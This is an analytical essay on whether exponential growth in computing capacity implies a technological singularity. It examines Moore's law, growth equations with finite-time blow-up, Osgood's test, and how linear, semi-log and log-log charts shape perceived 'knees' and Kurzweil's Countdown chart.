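# Does Exponential Growth in Computing Capacity Imply a Singularity?

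## What is being claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

A technological singularity is a supposed future period in which technology changes so quickly, or so strangely, that nobody living beforehand can foresee what comes after. One common argument for its approach starts from a chart of computing capacity, meaning how much computation is available. That quantity has grown for decades by something close to a constant percentage a year, which is what exponential growth means. Reduced to steps, the argument runs:

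1. Computing capacity doubles at a steady pace and will go on doing so.
2. Anything that doubles steadily sooner or later "explodes".
3. Therefore a singularity is coming.

Few people state the claim so baldly, but its parts are easy to find. In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) wrote that exponential growth begins almost imperceptibly and then "explodes with unexpected fury". He expected the growth rates of technology to look "essentially vertical" before the middle of this century. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) based his forecast of greater-than-human intelligence "largely" on the steady curve of hardware progress, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. In *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"*, the biomedical engineer Gerald Loeb (2015) gave a hostile summary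 of the argument as a recipe for combining exponential growth in electronics with exponential growth in brain science, then extrapolating until humans have put themselves out of business.

The standard objection to the move from step 2 to step 3 is that an exponential has no singularity in the relevant mathematical sense, which is a point where a formula stops giving a finite value, as 1/x does when x reaches zero. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every two years reaches about 34 million after fifty years and has 151 digits after a thousand. It is still finite at any date, because only a finite number of doublings come before it. A hyperbola does become infinite at a definite date, and on an ordinary chart the two curves can look much alike.

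Kurzweil illustrates step 2 with a parable. The owner of a lake sees lily pads covering less than 1 percent of the water and decides it is safe to go on holiday. Seven doublings later, a factor of 128, the pads cover the whole lake and the fish are dead. The arithmetic is correct, but the size of the lake determines the date of the disaster. On a lake a million times larger, the same seven doublings would have gone unnoticed. On a lake of any size, the growth stops when the pads reach the shore.

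### What Moore's law measures

Step 1 usually relies on Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel. An integrated circuit, or chip, is a single piece of silicon that carries many electronic components. Putting more components on a chip made each one cheaper until manufacturing failures outweighed the saving, so at any given time there was a number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put that number at 50. It had been doubling roughly every year, and he saw no reason for the pace to change much for at least ten years, so he projected 65,000 components per chip by 1975.

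Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, reported that the yearly doubling had held and explained it as the product of several trends. He estimated that the number of components had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, which together make 640. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to what he called "circuit and device cleverness", such as wasting less of the surface on isolation and wiring. He thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four, so he expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

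All of this concerns components on a chip, but "computing capacity" can mean at least three other things, which may grow at different rates: the speed of a single machine, the computation available per dollar, or the total installed in the world. Moore expected the manufacturing cost of a component to fall to a tenth in five years, which is a halving every 18 months, while the number of components doubled every 12 months. He treated speed separately, noting that a smaller structure can run faster for the same power per unit of area.

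Total installed capacity depends on spending as well as engineering. If computation per dollar doubles every two years, and spending on computers does too, then the amount of computation bought doubles every year, even if engineers work no faster. Careful models separate these two factors. For example, Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* describes a model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff that has separate symbols for the money spent on AI and the computing power per dollar.

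Popular statements about computing growth tend to combine different measures. Kurzweil uses "power" to cover price-performance, speed, capacity and bandwidth, and says it doubles about every year. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten (2018) gives Moore's law as a rule of thumb that the "speed and capacity" of computers double every 18 months. Over fifty years, an 18-month doubling multiplies capacity about ten billion times, as Felten says, whereas a two-year doubling multiplies it about 34 million times. These totals differ by a factor of roughly 300, so a chart of growing capacity is of little use as evidence unless it is labelled with the kind of capacity it shows.

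### Doubling time and relative growth rate

Suppose a company's computing capacity grows from 100 units to 141 after one year, then to 200, 283 and 400 in the following years. The yearly additions increase from 41 units to 59, 83 and 117, but each is about 41 percent of the capacity at the start of that year. This percentage is the relative growth rate, which is the increase per unit of time divided by the present size. The doubling time, here two years, is another way to express the same rate. A lower rate means a longer doubling time. Felten gives the example of a bank account that earns 1 percent a year and takes about 70 years to double.

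Under exponential growth, the relative growth rate and the doubling time both stay constant. Exponential growth is "accelerating" in the sense that each year adds more than the last, as happens with any steady doubling. Growth is faster than exponential only if the relative rate itself rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before.

Kurzweil also describes a "second level" of exponential growth in information technology, in which the growth rate itself rises because people put more resources into improving computers as they become more cost-effective. Growth is double exponential if the logarithm of a quantity grows exponentially. It eventually exceeds any ordinary exponential but, like ordinary exponential growth, is finite at every date.

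### What people mean by "singularity"

The word "singularity" entered the subject in 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about the ever-accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The phrase is vague, and later writers have used the word in many ways. Sandberg counts nine meanings in the literature. One of them, the inflexion point, is the moment when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down, which is nearly the opposite of what most people mean.

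Four of the nine matter most here.

*Accelerating change* is exponential or faster growth in technology, along with the social change that goes with it. Sandberg puts Kurzweil in this category. If "singularity" means this, step 3 follows easily, because it only restates step 1.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an *intelligence explosion* in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). In the passage Vinge quotes, Good reasons that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could build an even better one.

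In Vinge's version of the singularity, which Sandberg calls the *prediction horizon*, the models people use to think about the future no longer apply once something smarter than people drives progress.

*Infinite progress* means that the rate of progress in some domain goes to infinity in finite time. Sandberg says that few people, if any, find this plausible. The one possible exception he finds is Frank Tipler's Omega Point theory, in which there is an infinite amount of information at the final collapse of the universe.

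The objection about exponentials defeats the argument only on the last of these readings, which almost nobody defends. Sandberg complains that the word "singularity" has misled people into assuming that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, and so into dismissing the idea as unphysical.

Good's and Vinge's ideas don't need an infinite quantity, but they don't follow from steady doubling alone. They also need the premise that enough computing capacity will lead to machines of greater-than-human intelligence. Growth then matters only because it carries hardware past some threshold, and nobody knew where that threshold was. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop at which some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain, while others thought the gap might be as much as a factor of ten billion. If the speed of the largest machines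 doubled every two years, closing the smaller gap would take about 20 years and closing the larger one about 66. Vinge allowed that if the gap was the larger one, the singularity might never come, because hardware progress would level off once people could no longer automate the design work needed to sustain it.

### The event-horizon reply

In *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), Kevin Kelly argued that a steadily growing exponential will seem about to shoot up to infinity "just about now" whenever one looks at it. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, replied that Kelly had the wrong metaphor. He compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, the surface past which an outside observer cannot easily see. Densities there, he wrote, are large but not infinite, so "discussions of infinity are not relevant".

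This accurately describes what he meant. He had already written in his book that growth rates would stay finite, and he estimated that the twenty-first century would bring on the order of 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. We can reproduce that figure by assuming that each of ten decades runs at twice the pace of the decade before, starting from double the 2000 pace. The total is then 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years, which is very large but finite.

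Still, his critics' mathematical reading has a basis in the book. The same chapter introduces the word with a plot of 1/x rising without limit as x nears zero, before discussing black holes. Nearly twenty years after his reply, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) still explained the name with a function that has "shot off toward infinity".

The reply therefore addresses only the criticism of the word and leaves open what the growth curve does. An event horizon has a definite location, but an exponential curve has no distinctive point. Kurzweil grants this, saying that mathematically an exponential "looks the same everywhere". He still calls the growth explosive "once the curve reaches transformative levels", and offers the early Internet as his example. When the Arpanet grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. When the network grew from 10 million to 80 million,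 the curve had the same shape but the consequences were far larger. The example is good, but the later growth is special because of how many people the network reached by then. The curve can give a date for reaching a given level, but showing why that level should transform the world takes a separate argument. The metaphor also doesn't specify whether the growth up to that level is exponential, double exponential or hyperbolic.

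### Felten's version of the objection

Felten says that singularity theory is fundamentally a claim about the future growth rate of machine intelligence, not of machine capacity. He then points out that exponential growth is ordinary, since economies and savings both grow exponentially over the long term. Computers stand out for how high their growth rate has been, but exponential growth means growth at a constant rate, however high.

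On his account, a literal singularity would need doubling times that keep shrinking until they reach zero, and he knows of no theoretical reason to expect that. He correctly adds that even "ordinary" super-exponential growth falls short of a literal singularity, because the doubling times have to shrink fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. Under double exponential growth, they don't shrink that fast.

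Felten goes further and says that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows super-exponentially over time. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, disputed this in the comments under the essay. He wrote that world economic output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950, but that over longer periods almost every measure of human output has grown faster than exponentially. By his figures, population growth rose from 0.001 percent a year to 0.01, then 0.1, then 1 percent, which cut the doubling time from about 70,000 years to about 70. If these figures are even roughly right, Felten's generalisation is wrong, although his point about exponentials still holds.

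Christiano agreed that growth rates cannot rise forever. He wanted to know whether they had already reached their limit or could still rise to 10 percent a year, or 100 percent, since most people would count a large enough rise as a singularity. An economy growing at 100 percent a year would double annually. By Moore's count, the number of components on a chip also doubled annually from 1959 to 1975, and then its growth slowed.

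## Which growth laws reach infinity at a finite date

Whether a growing quantity becomes infinite at some definite date depends on how its growth responds to its own size. One short equation covers the main cases:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the amount of computing capacity, which could be any of the three kinds, and dA/dt is the rate at which it grows. The constant k scales that rate. The power r, called the returns exponent, determines how strongly the rate depends on A. When A doubles, the growth rate doubles if r is 1, quadruples if r is 2, and doesn't change if r is 0.

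Dividing both sides by A gives the relative growth rate, kA^(r − 1). If r is 1, this rate stays at k however large A becomes. If r is above 1, the rate rises as A grows, and if r is below 1, it falls.

### Solving the equation

When r = 1, a quantity that starts at size 1 grows exponentially as A = e^(kt), where e is about 2.718 and t is the time since the start. It doubles every 0.693/k years and is finite at every date.

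For r = 2, the equation is dA/dt = kA². Collecting the A's on one side gives dA/A² = k dt. Integrating, which means adding up all the small changes since the start, gives 1 − 1/A = kt for a quantity that starts at 1. This rearranges to

A = 1/(1 − kt)

The denominator starts at 1 and falls by the same amount every year. It reaches zero at t = 1/k, where the formula no longer gives a finite value. The reciprocal 1/A therefore falls along a straight line to zero. The reciprocal of an exponential also falls, but it only halves with each doubling time, so it never reaches zero.

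Adding up the doubling times gives the same date. Growing from 1 to 2 takes a time of 1/(2k), from 2 to 4 takes 1/(4k), and from 4 to 8 takes 1/(8k). Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … adds up to 1, infinitely many doublings take a total time of 1/k.

Other exponents above 1 behave similarly. Polyanin and Shingareva (2017), in *Numerical integration of blow-up problems on the basis of non-local transformations*, give the solution for all of them. It has the form

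A = C/(t* − t)^(1/(r − 1))

where C is a constant and t* is the date of the singularity. An exponent of 3 gives one over the square root of the time remaining, and an exponent of 1.5 gives one over its square. All of these count as hyperbolic growth. Their formula for the date becomes simple once it is written in terms of the relative growth rate at the start: t* is 1 divided by (r − 1) times that rate. The relative growth rate at any later moment is 1/(r − 1) divided by the time left, so it goes to infinity along with A.

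For r below 1, the solution starting from A = 1 at t = 0 is A = (1 + (1 − r)kt)^(1/(1 − r)). This is a straight line if r is 0 and a quadratic if r is ½. Even r = 0.999 gives growth only as the thousandth power of time, which every growing exponential eventually overtakes. None of these curves has a singularity in the future, but Sandberg points out that each starts from zero at a finite date in the past. With r = ½, that date is 2/k years before the quantity reaches 1.

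Only exponential growth (r = 1) avoids both reaching infinity at a finite future date and starting from zero at a finite past date. Sandberg describes economists who considered both outcomes implausible for the growth of knowledge, and concluded that only exponential growth was a plausible law. He replies that a model doesn't need to hold for all time, and he is right. A parabola continues below the ground, but it still describes the path of a thrown ball very well.

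### Three curves from the same start

Suppose three quantities start at size 1 and initially grow at a relative rate k of about 0.347 a year, which corresponds to doubling every two years. The first is an exponential, whose relative growth rate stays constant. The second is the double exponential exp(exp(kt) − 1), where exp(x) means e^x, and its relative growth rate doubles every two years. The third is the hyperbola 1/(1 − kt), whose relative growth rate doubles whenever its size does.

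| Years from start | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.51 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| 2.5 | 2.38 | 3.97 | 7.49 |
| 2.89 (that is, 1/k) | 2.72 | 5.57 | infinite |

After six months the highest and lowest of the three differ by less than 2 percent. After a full year the double exponential and the hyperbola are still only about 1 percent apart, although one of them has less than two years left and the other will go on for ever. Writing x for kt and expanding each formula in powers of x shows why:

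- exponential: 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + …
- double exponential: 1 + x + x² + 5x³/6 + …
- hyperbola: 1 + x + x² + x³ + …

The double exponential and the hyperbola agree up to the x² term, so they start with the same growth rate and the same acceleration. The later terms hardly matter while x is small. You therefore can't tell from a quantity's initial growth rate and acceleration, even if you know both exactly, whether it will reach infinity at a finite date.

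The three growth laws diverge widely later on. The exponential takes 40 years to reach a million, the double exponential takes 7.8 years, and the hyperbola gets there about 91 seconds before its final date. Going from a million to a trillion takes the exponential another 40 years, the double exponential another 1.9 years, and the hyperbola less than the remaining 91 seconds.

A step-by-step calculation of such a curve can easily miss the date. Polyanin and Shingareva report that the usual explicit methods, which calculate each value from the one before, keep producing ever larger finite numbers until shortly after the singularity, when the numbers become too large for the computer to represent. A spreadsheet can go wrong in the same way. If it starts from 1 and adds kA² once a year, it gives 1.3, 2.0, 3.3 and 7.2. The value at the end of the third year is 3.3, but the true solution has already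 gone to infinity by then.

### The exponential as a limit of hyperbolas

An exponent of 2 is a big jump from 1, so it is natural to ask what happens in between. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, wrote exponents a little above 1 as (n + 1)/n, so that n = 1 gives an exponent of 2 and n = 10 gives 1.1. Starting from 1, with k also set to 1, the solution is

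x = (n/(n − t))^n

which becomes infinite at t = n. Moravec says he was surprised that merely changing the exponent from 1 to 2 had produced a singularity. His formula shows where it comes from. As the exponent falls towards 1, n increases and the date recedes, but it vanishes only when the exponent is exactly 1.

If a quantity initially grows at a rate that would double it in two years, it reaches the singularity in 2.9 years with an exponent of 2, 5.8 years with an exponent of 1.5, 29 years with 1.1, and 289 years with 1.01.

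Moravec notes that e^t is classically defined as the limit of (n/(n − t))^n as n grows without bound. The hyperbolas therefore approach the exponential as their singularities move infinitely far into the future. Over any fixed period, some hyperbola stays as close to the exponential as desired.

With an exponent of 1.01 and the same initial doubling time of two years, the hyperbola reaches 34 after ten years, while the exponential doubles five times and reaches 32. The gap is about 6 percent, and an exponent of 1.001 would cut it to 0.6 percent. The two are even harder to tell apart in real data, because nobody knows the initial growth rate in advance. An exponential with a slightly higher rate, chosen to match the hyperbola at both ends of the ten years, stays within about 1.5 percent of it throughout. Measurement errors of a few percent would hide the difference.

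A long record rules out the larger exponents. If a single law with a constant k had governed a quantity for fifty years from that start, the exponent would have to be below about 1.06, because with a higher one the quantity would already have reached infinity. But the record can't lower that limit to 1, so a quantity can fit an exponential very well and still possibly reach a singularity centuries from now.

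### A test for any growth law

Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date, but growth can be faster than exponential without doing so. Every exponent above 1 has led to a singularity so far because the growth laws have used powers of A, as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He replaces kA^r with an arbitrary function f(A), so that dA/dt = f(A), and asks how long A takes to reach infinity.

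At size A, the quantity is rising at speed f(A), so a small further gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting size A₀ gives the total:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

The quantity reaches infinity at the date given by the integral if the integral is finite, and never does if it is infinite. The function f must also stay positive as the quantity grows, since otherwise the growth stalls.

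W. F. Osgood published the test in 1898, and Ceballos-Lira, Macías-Díaz and Villa (2010), in *A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion for integral equations*, call it Osgood's test. It applies to a quantity whose growth depends only on its present size. Ichida (2026), in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*, shows that when growth also depends on an accumulated memory of the past, a quantity can reach infinity at a finite date even though it would not under the same equation without the memory.

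Four laws show how the test works, with "log" meaning the natural logarithm:

- For f(A) = A, the time needed to reach size A is log A − log A₀. This increases without limit, so there is no singularity.
- For f(A) = A log A, the time is log log A − log log A₀. This also increases without limit, though extremely slowly.
- For f(A) = A(log A)², the time is 1/log A₀ − 1/log A. It never exceeds 1/log A₀, so there is a singularity.
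- For f(A) = A², the time is 1/A₀ − 1/A. It never exceeds 1/A₀, and the curve is the hyperbola already solved.

The logarithmic laws need a start above 1, because log A is zero at 1 and the quantity would not move.

The law A log A grows faster than any exponential, because its relative growth rate, log A, rises without limit, but it has no singularity. A quantity that starts at e reaches 10^100 after 5.4 units of time. Squaring that number to reach 10^200 takes another 0.69 units, as does each later squaring. This is double exponential growth, in which a quantity squares at regular intervals, much as it doubles at regular intervals under exponential growth.

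Moravec had found the same thing with a slightly different equation, dx/dt = x(1 + log x). The added 1 lets growth start from x = 1, and the solution is the double exponential exp(exp(t) − 1) from the comparison above. When he squared the factor in brackets, the solution had a singularity. He also tried raising the factor to the power (n + 1)/n, and again the singularity moved later as n increased. The double exponential is thus also a limit of singular curves, and telling it apart from them with early data is no easier than telling an exponential from hyperbolas.

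Ord's appendix lists the growth that many laws produce. The selection below adds the time each law takes to reach infinity from a starting value of A₀.

| f(A) | A grows roughly as | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| √A | t² | never |
| A | e^t | never |
| A log A | exp(e^t) | never |
| A log A log log A | exp(exp(e^t)) | never |
| A(log A)² | exp(1/(t* − t)) | 1/log A₀ |
| A^1.001 | 1/(t* − t)^1000 | 1,000/A₀^0.001 |
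| A² | 1/(t* − t) | 1/A₀ |
| A³ | 1/√(t* − t) | 1/(2A₀²) |
| e^A | −log(t* − t) | e^(−A₀) |

Within the family kA^r, growth is exponential when r = 1 and reaches infinity at a finite date for any r above 1, so no law in the family falls between the two. The laws with logarithms fill that gap. Ord grants that the gap is narrow in this continuous setting, although it becomes much wider if growth happens in discrete steps. Still, a modeller who allows only powers of A will predict a singularity whenever the growth rate rises.

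Ord gives an example of growth that stays finite but that someone used to the power law might mistake for a hyperbola. Suppose some measure of capability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If the pattern continues, the measure grows as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. After two years it will have grown about three-trillion-fold, far more than any ordinary exponential drawn through the early months would predict, but it is finite at every date.

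Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date need not be hyperbolic. Three laws can start at size 1, with an initial growth rate equal to that of a two-year doubling, and all become infinite after 2.89 years, but differ widely before then. After two and a half years, Moravec's law with the squared factor has reached about 656, the hyperbola 7.5, and a quantity that grows at a speed proportional to e^A only 3.0. A day before the end, the hyperbola is at about 1,050 and the e^A curve at 8. The e^A curve looks much like an exponential until just before it becomes infinite.

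### When the pace itself changes

All these laws assume that k stays constant. Ceballos-Lira and colleagues extend the test to equations in which a time-varying factor multiplies f(A). A singularity occurs only if the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting size to infinity is smaller than the integral of that factor over all future time.

When growth is proportional to A, the integral is infinite, so an outside factor that is finite at every date cannot produce a singularity. Kurzweil's "second level" of growth is an example. In the model Sandberg describes, the outside factor is computing resources, which grow exponentially and independently of A. If the resources double every two years and A starts growing at the pace used above, A follows exactly the double exponential in the first table.

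The extended test also shows that strong feedback can produce steady growth. Suppose r is 2, but progress keeps getting harder, so that k shrinks over time from 0.347. If k halves every four years, the quantity still reaches infinity, but after four years instead of the 2.9 it would take with constant k. If k halves every year, growth levels off at twice the starting size. If k halves every two years, the quantity follows an ordinary exponential with a two-year doubling. This requires k to shrink at exactly that rate, and nothing in the mathematics explains why it should, but no one could tell this case from one in which r was always 1 by looking at a chart of the quantity alone.

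### Why a finite record cannot settle the matter

The integral in Ord's test runs to infinity, so the answer depends on how the quantity would grow at sizes it has never reached. Suppose a quantity doubles every two years until it has grown a million-fold, which takes about 40 years. If its speed of increase is then proportional to the square of its size, with no jump in the growth rate, it becomes infinite 2.9 years after the changeover. Conversely, a quantity that follows a hyperbola up to a million and then settles into a constant relative growth rate never becomes infinite.

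For this reason, Ord says that without strong assumptions about the form of f, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm a coming singularity nor rule it out. He would still count a measured exponent above 1 as evidence for a singularity and an exponent below 1 as evidence against it. The strength of that evidence depends on whether there is reason to think the same law will hold at larger sizes.

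## The same trend on linear and logarithmic axes

If a quantity such as the number of calculations a dollar buys starts at 1 and doubles every two years, it reaches 1,048,576 after 40 years, or 20 doublings. On linear axes, equal distances represent equal amounts, so an increase from 1 to 2 takes up the same height as one from 1,000,001 to 1,000,002. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiples, so an increase from 1 to 2 takes up the same height as one from 500,000 to 1,000,000. A semi-log plot has time on a linear horizontal axis and the quantity on a logarithmic vertical axis.

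Suppose both charts are 20 centimetres tall and just fit the series. On the semi-log plot, each doubling then takes up exactly one centimetre.

| Year | Size | Height on linear axes | Height on a semi-log plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0002 mm | 0 cm |
| 10 | 32 | 0.006 mm | 5 cm |
| 20 | 1,024 | 0.2 mm | 10 cm |
| 30 | 32,768 | 6 mm | 15 cm |
| 38 | 524,288 | 10 cm | 19 cm |
| 40 | 1,048,576 | 20 cm | 20 cm |

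If capacity doubles every two years, its curve on linear axes stays below 1 percent of its final height until the last 13.3 years, because a hundredfold increase takes 6.64 doublings. The thousandfold growth of the first twenty years is too small to see, while the last two years account for half the chart's height. With a logarithmic vertical axis, the same trend is a straight line from corner to corner.

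### Where the knee comes from

The linear chart seems to have a knee, where the nearly flat curve turns upwards. Kurzweil labels one on a linear chart of "technology capability" and defines it as the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable. He writes that the pace of basic technical change and the capacity of information technology are both beginning to reach this stage, and that the trend soon becomes explosive afterwards.

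But the position of the knee depends on the frame of the chart. Let s be the number of years before the right-hand edge, and let the top of the chart be the quantity's value at that edge. At s years before the edge, the curve stands at

2^(−s/2)

of the full height. The formula contains no calendar date, so every 40-year window gives the same picture. If we move the window ten years later, to run from year 10 to year 50, every value is 32 times the one that stood in its place before. The top of the scale is also 32 times higher, so the two changes cancel. The value for year 40, which used to touch the top of the chart, now lies 6 millimetres above the bottom, in what looks like the flat part.

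Even within one window, the chart's proportions affect where the knee appears. If the knee is the point where the drawn curve bends most sharply, a square chart puts it 8.6 years before the right-hand edge, at 5 percent of the height. Making the chart twice as wide as it is tall moves the knee two years later. In a window of only four years, the curve starts at a quarter of its final height and hardly seems to have a knee. Kurzweil notes that a short stretch of an exponential looks like a straight line, and he blames this for forecasters' habit of assuming that the current pace of change will continue.

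Unlike an exponential, a hyperbola changes shape when the window moves. In a 40-year window on 1/(t* − t), the curve starts at 33 percent of its final height if the window ends 20 years before t*, 20 percent if it ends ten years before, and 2.4 percent if it ends one year before. The shape changes because the window is moving closer to t*, where the curve goes to infinity. Among continuous growth curves, only exponentials look the same in every window of a given length when scaled to the same final height.

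### The dispute over the knee

The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson wrote in a comment on his own blog that an exponential has no knee, and that if you wait five years and plot it again, the perceived knee will have moved forward by five years. Kelly uses the same reasoning in The Technium to argue that the singularity always seems near. He illustrates it with charts by Philip Winston in which a curve seems to become vertical in thirty years. When Winston extends the chart by ten years, the formerly vertical stretch looks flatter and a new vertical stretch appears at the edge.

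Kelly exaggerates when he says the slope at the edge is infinite. On a square chart of the 40-year series, the curve reaches the edge at about 86 degrees, and a longer window would make it steeper. But his main point is right that a steep right-hand edge does not show whether the present is special, because readers at every earlier date would have seen one too.

Kurzweil replies that growth becomes explosive once it reaches transformative levels. This redefines the knee as the date when people start to notice the effects, and the bend in a linear chart does not help find that date.

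Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies growth curves, locates the knee by assuming that growth has an upper limit. In *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), he treats every real exponential as the early part of an S-curve, which rises towards that limit and levels off. The knee can then come no later than when growth reaches about 13 percent of the limit. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he places it roughly where the S-curve begins to fall below the exponential, with growth by about a factor of ten still to come.

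This makes the knee independent of the frame, but it is of little use for predicting an explosion. A forecaster has to know the ceiling in advance to find the knee, and the quantity has only three or four doublings left after that point.

### Kelly's slip about log-log plots

Kelly also says that an exponential becomes a perfectly straight line on a log-log graph, which has logarithmic scales on both axes. That is true of a semi-log plot. Taking logarithms of A = e^(kt) gives

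log A = kt

so the logarithm of the quantity rises in proportion to time itself. If the time axis is also logarithmic, the line bends.

Whether the line curves upwards or flattens depends on the point from which we count time. If we count from the start of the series, each equal step to the right covers a longer period than the last, so the line curves upwards. If we count backwards from the present, as in Kelly's example, the line flattens as it approaches the present. The step from 40 years ago to 20 years ago covers ten doublings, while the equally wide step from two years ago to one year ago covers only half a doubling.

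So Kelly is also wrong that any log-log graph of a function shows a singularity at time zero. An exponential on such a graph levels off at today's value. A straight line that keeps climbing as the time left shrinks towards zero indicates a hyperbola.

### How each growth law looks

The slope of a line on a semi-log plot is proportional to the relative growth rate. A straight line means the rate is constant, an upward bend means it is rising, and a downward bend means it is falling.

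A double exponential and a hyperbola therefore both bend upwards, but the hyperbola's doubling times shrink faster. The two curves compared earlier both start at the pace of a two-year doubling. The double exponential's first three doublings take 1.52, 0.99 and 0.74 years. The hyperbola's take 1.44, 0.72 and 0.36 years, and its line soon approaches a vertical asymptote.

An S-curve starts out almost straight on a semi-log plot, then becomes less steep and levels off at its ceiling. But a curve can flatten without having a ceiling. A quantity that grows as the square of time also becomes less steep on this plot, because its relative growth rate keeps falling, but it eventually passes every level.

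To make a hyperbola straight, we need logarithmic scales on both axes and a time axis that shows the time left until t*. Taking logarithms of A = C/(t* − t)^p gives

log A = log C − p log(t* − t)

If the horizontal axis runs from long before t* on the left to shortly before it on the right, the plot is a rising straight line with slope p, and the returns exponent is 1 + 1/p.

| Growth law | Semi-log plot | Log-log plot against time left until t* |
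|---|---|---|
| Square of time | bends over, never levels off | bends over |
| Exponential | straight | bends over |
| Double exponential | bends upwards | bends upwards, then over shortly before t* |
| Hyperbola | bends upwards to a wall at t* | straight |
| S-curve | straight at first, then levels off | bends over |

The second kind of chart can't be drawn until someone chooses t*. Suppose a quantity follows 1/(50 − t), which becomes infinite in year 50, and we have data for the first 40 years. With t* correctly set to 50, the slope is 1 throughout. If we set t* to 60, the slope rises from 1.2 to 2 and the line bends upwards. If we set it to 45, the slope falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and the line flattens. A modeller who tries different dates until the line looks straight has used the data to choose the axis, so the straightness isn't independent confirmation.

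A commenter on *1960 the Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, a blog essay about the history of economic growth, objected to how sensitive the analysis was to the end date and asked why 2020 was a better choice than 2100.

Even an exponential looks nearly straight on a log-log plot against the time left until t* if t* is distant enough. If we plot the 40-year series against the time left until year 1000, its slope goes from 347 to 333, a change of only 4 percent. A reader could mistake this exact exponential for a hyperbola with an exponent of about 1.003 and predict a singularity in year 1000. A nearly straight line on a log-log plot is therefore weak evidence for a hyperbola unless t* is close compared with the length of the record.

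### The "Countdown to Singularity" chart

Kurzweil's best-known log-log chart shows major events in the history of life and technology, from the origin of life to the personal computer, rather than computing capacity. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the number of years until the next event. The gaps shrink from two billion years, between the origin of life and the first complex cells, to 14 years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points lie close to a straight line, which Kurzweil takes as a sign of continual acceleration. A second version keeps the logarithmic vertical scale but makes the horizontal axis linear, and nearly all the events cluster at the right-hand edge.

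On the straight line, the gap between one event and the next is a roughly constant fraction of the time from the first event to the present. If that fraction is one half, an event four billion years ago is followed by one two billion years ago, then one a billion years ago, and so on. Each event halves the time left, so the line implies infinitely many events before the present, which acceleration alone would not. The rate of events is inversely proportional to the time left. This is a hyperbola, and the date t* at which it becomes infinite is whatever date the chart counts back from.

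Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before the present, so the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the previous month in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005). The extended line implied that world-changing inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Drum agreed with most of Kurzweil's thesis, but asked why the singularity was not already imminent, rather than due in 2045 as Kurzweil expected.

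Kurzweil answered by email that a log-log plot can't be extended into the future because its time axis is logarithmic, and that the line only shows that change has accelerated in the past. To extend a trend, he wrote, one should plot the measured value on a logarithmic axis against time on a linear one, and also check that the trend won't run into a limit. Kurzweil gave the same answer to Kelly, who had reproduced Drum's extended chart, calling the extension "utterly invalid".

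He is right that a time axis counting back from the present cannot show the future. But Drum's extension covered the thirty years up to the previous month, which were all in the past, so the chart can show them. The pattern fails in those years. Either it had ended by about 1975 or it was a product of the list of events from the start.

The alternative Kurzweil recommends also assumes a different growth law. He says the rate of basic technical change is "right now doubling every decade", which is exponential growth. If the rate had always doubled that fast, the gap between major events a thousand years ago would have been 2^100 times as long as today's, far longer than the age of the universe, so a ten-year doubling can describe only the recent past. The straight line on the "Countdown" chart covers billions of years because it represents hyperbolic growth, which would put the singularity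 at the date the chart was drawn.

Moving t* to 2045 would hardly affect most of the chart, because adding 40 years to an interval of a million years makes no visible difference. Only the last few points would shift noticeably. The personal computer would lie about 70 years before t* instead of 30, and its 14-year gap would fall from roughly half the time left before t* to a fifth. The straight stretch through prehistory therefore doesn't support 2045 over any other date within a few centuries.

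### Would any list of events give the same line?

Some of the straightness comes from the axes. The gap between one past event and the next can't be longer than the time from the earlier event to the present, so no point can lie above the diagonal where the two are equal. Points can fall below it, but a logarithmic scale makes the distance look small. Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) calls the log-log chart "extraordinarily forgiving", since doubling or halving any value barely moves its point. Kurzweil's axes cover about nine factors of ten. If they were 20 centimetres long, a factor-of-two error would move a point by about 7 millimetres.

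But the axes alone don't guarantee the line. If 28 events had happened at a steady pace over four billion years, every gap would be about 140 million years and the points would lie along a horizontal band. To produce the diagonal, a list must include events at every scale, some from billions of years ago, some from millions, some from thousands and some from the last century. The diagonal then follows almost automatically. If we scatter 28 events uniformly at random along the logarithmic time axis, from four billion years ago to thirty years ago, on average about 86 percent of the points will lie within a factor of ten of the diagonal.

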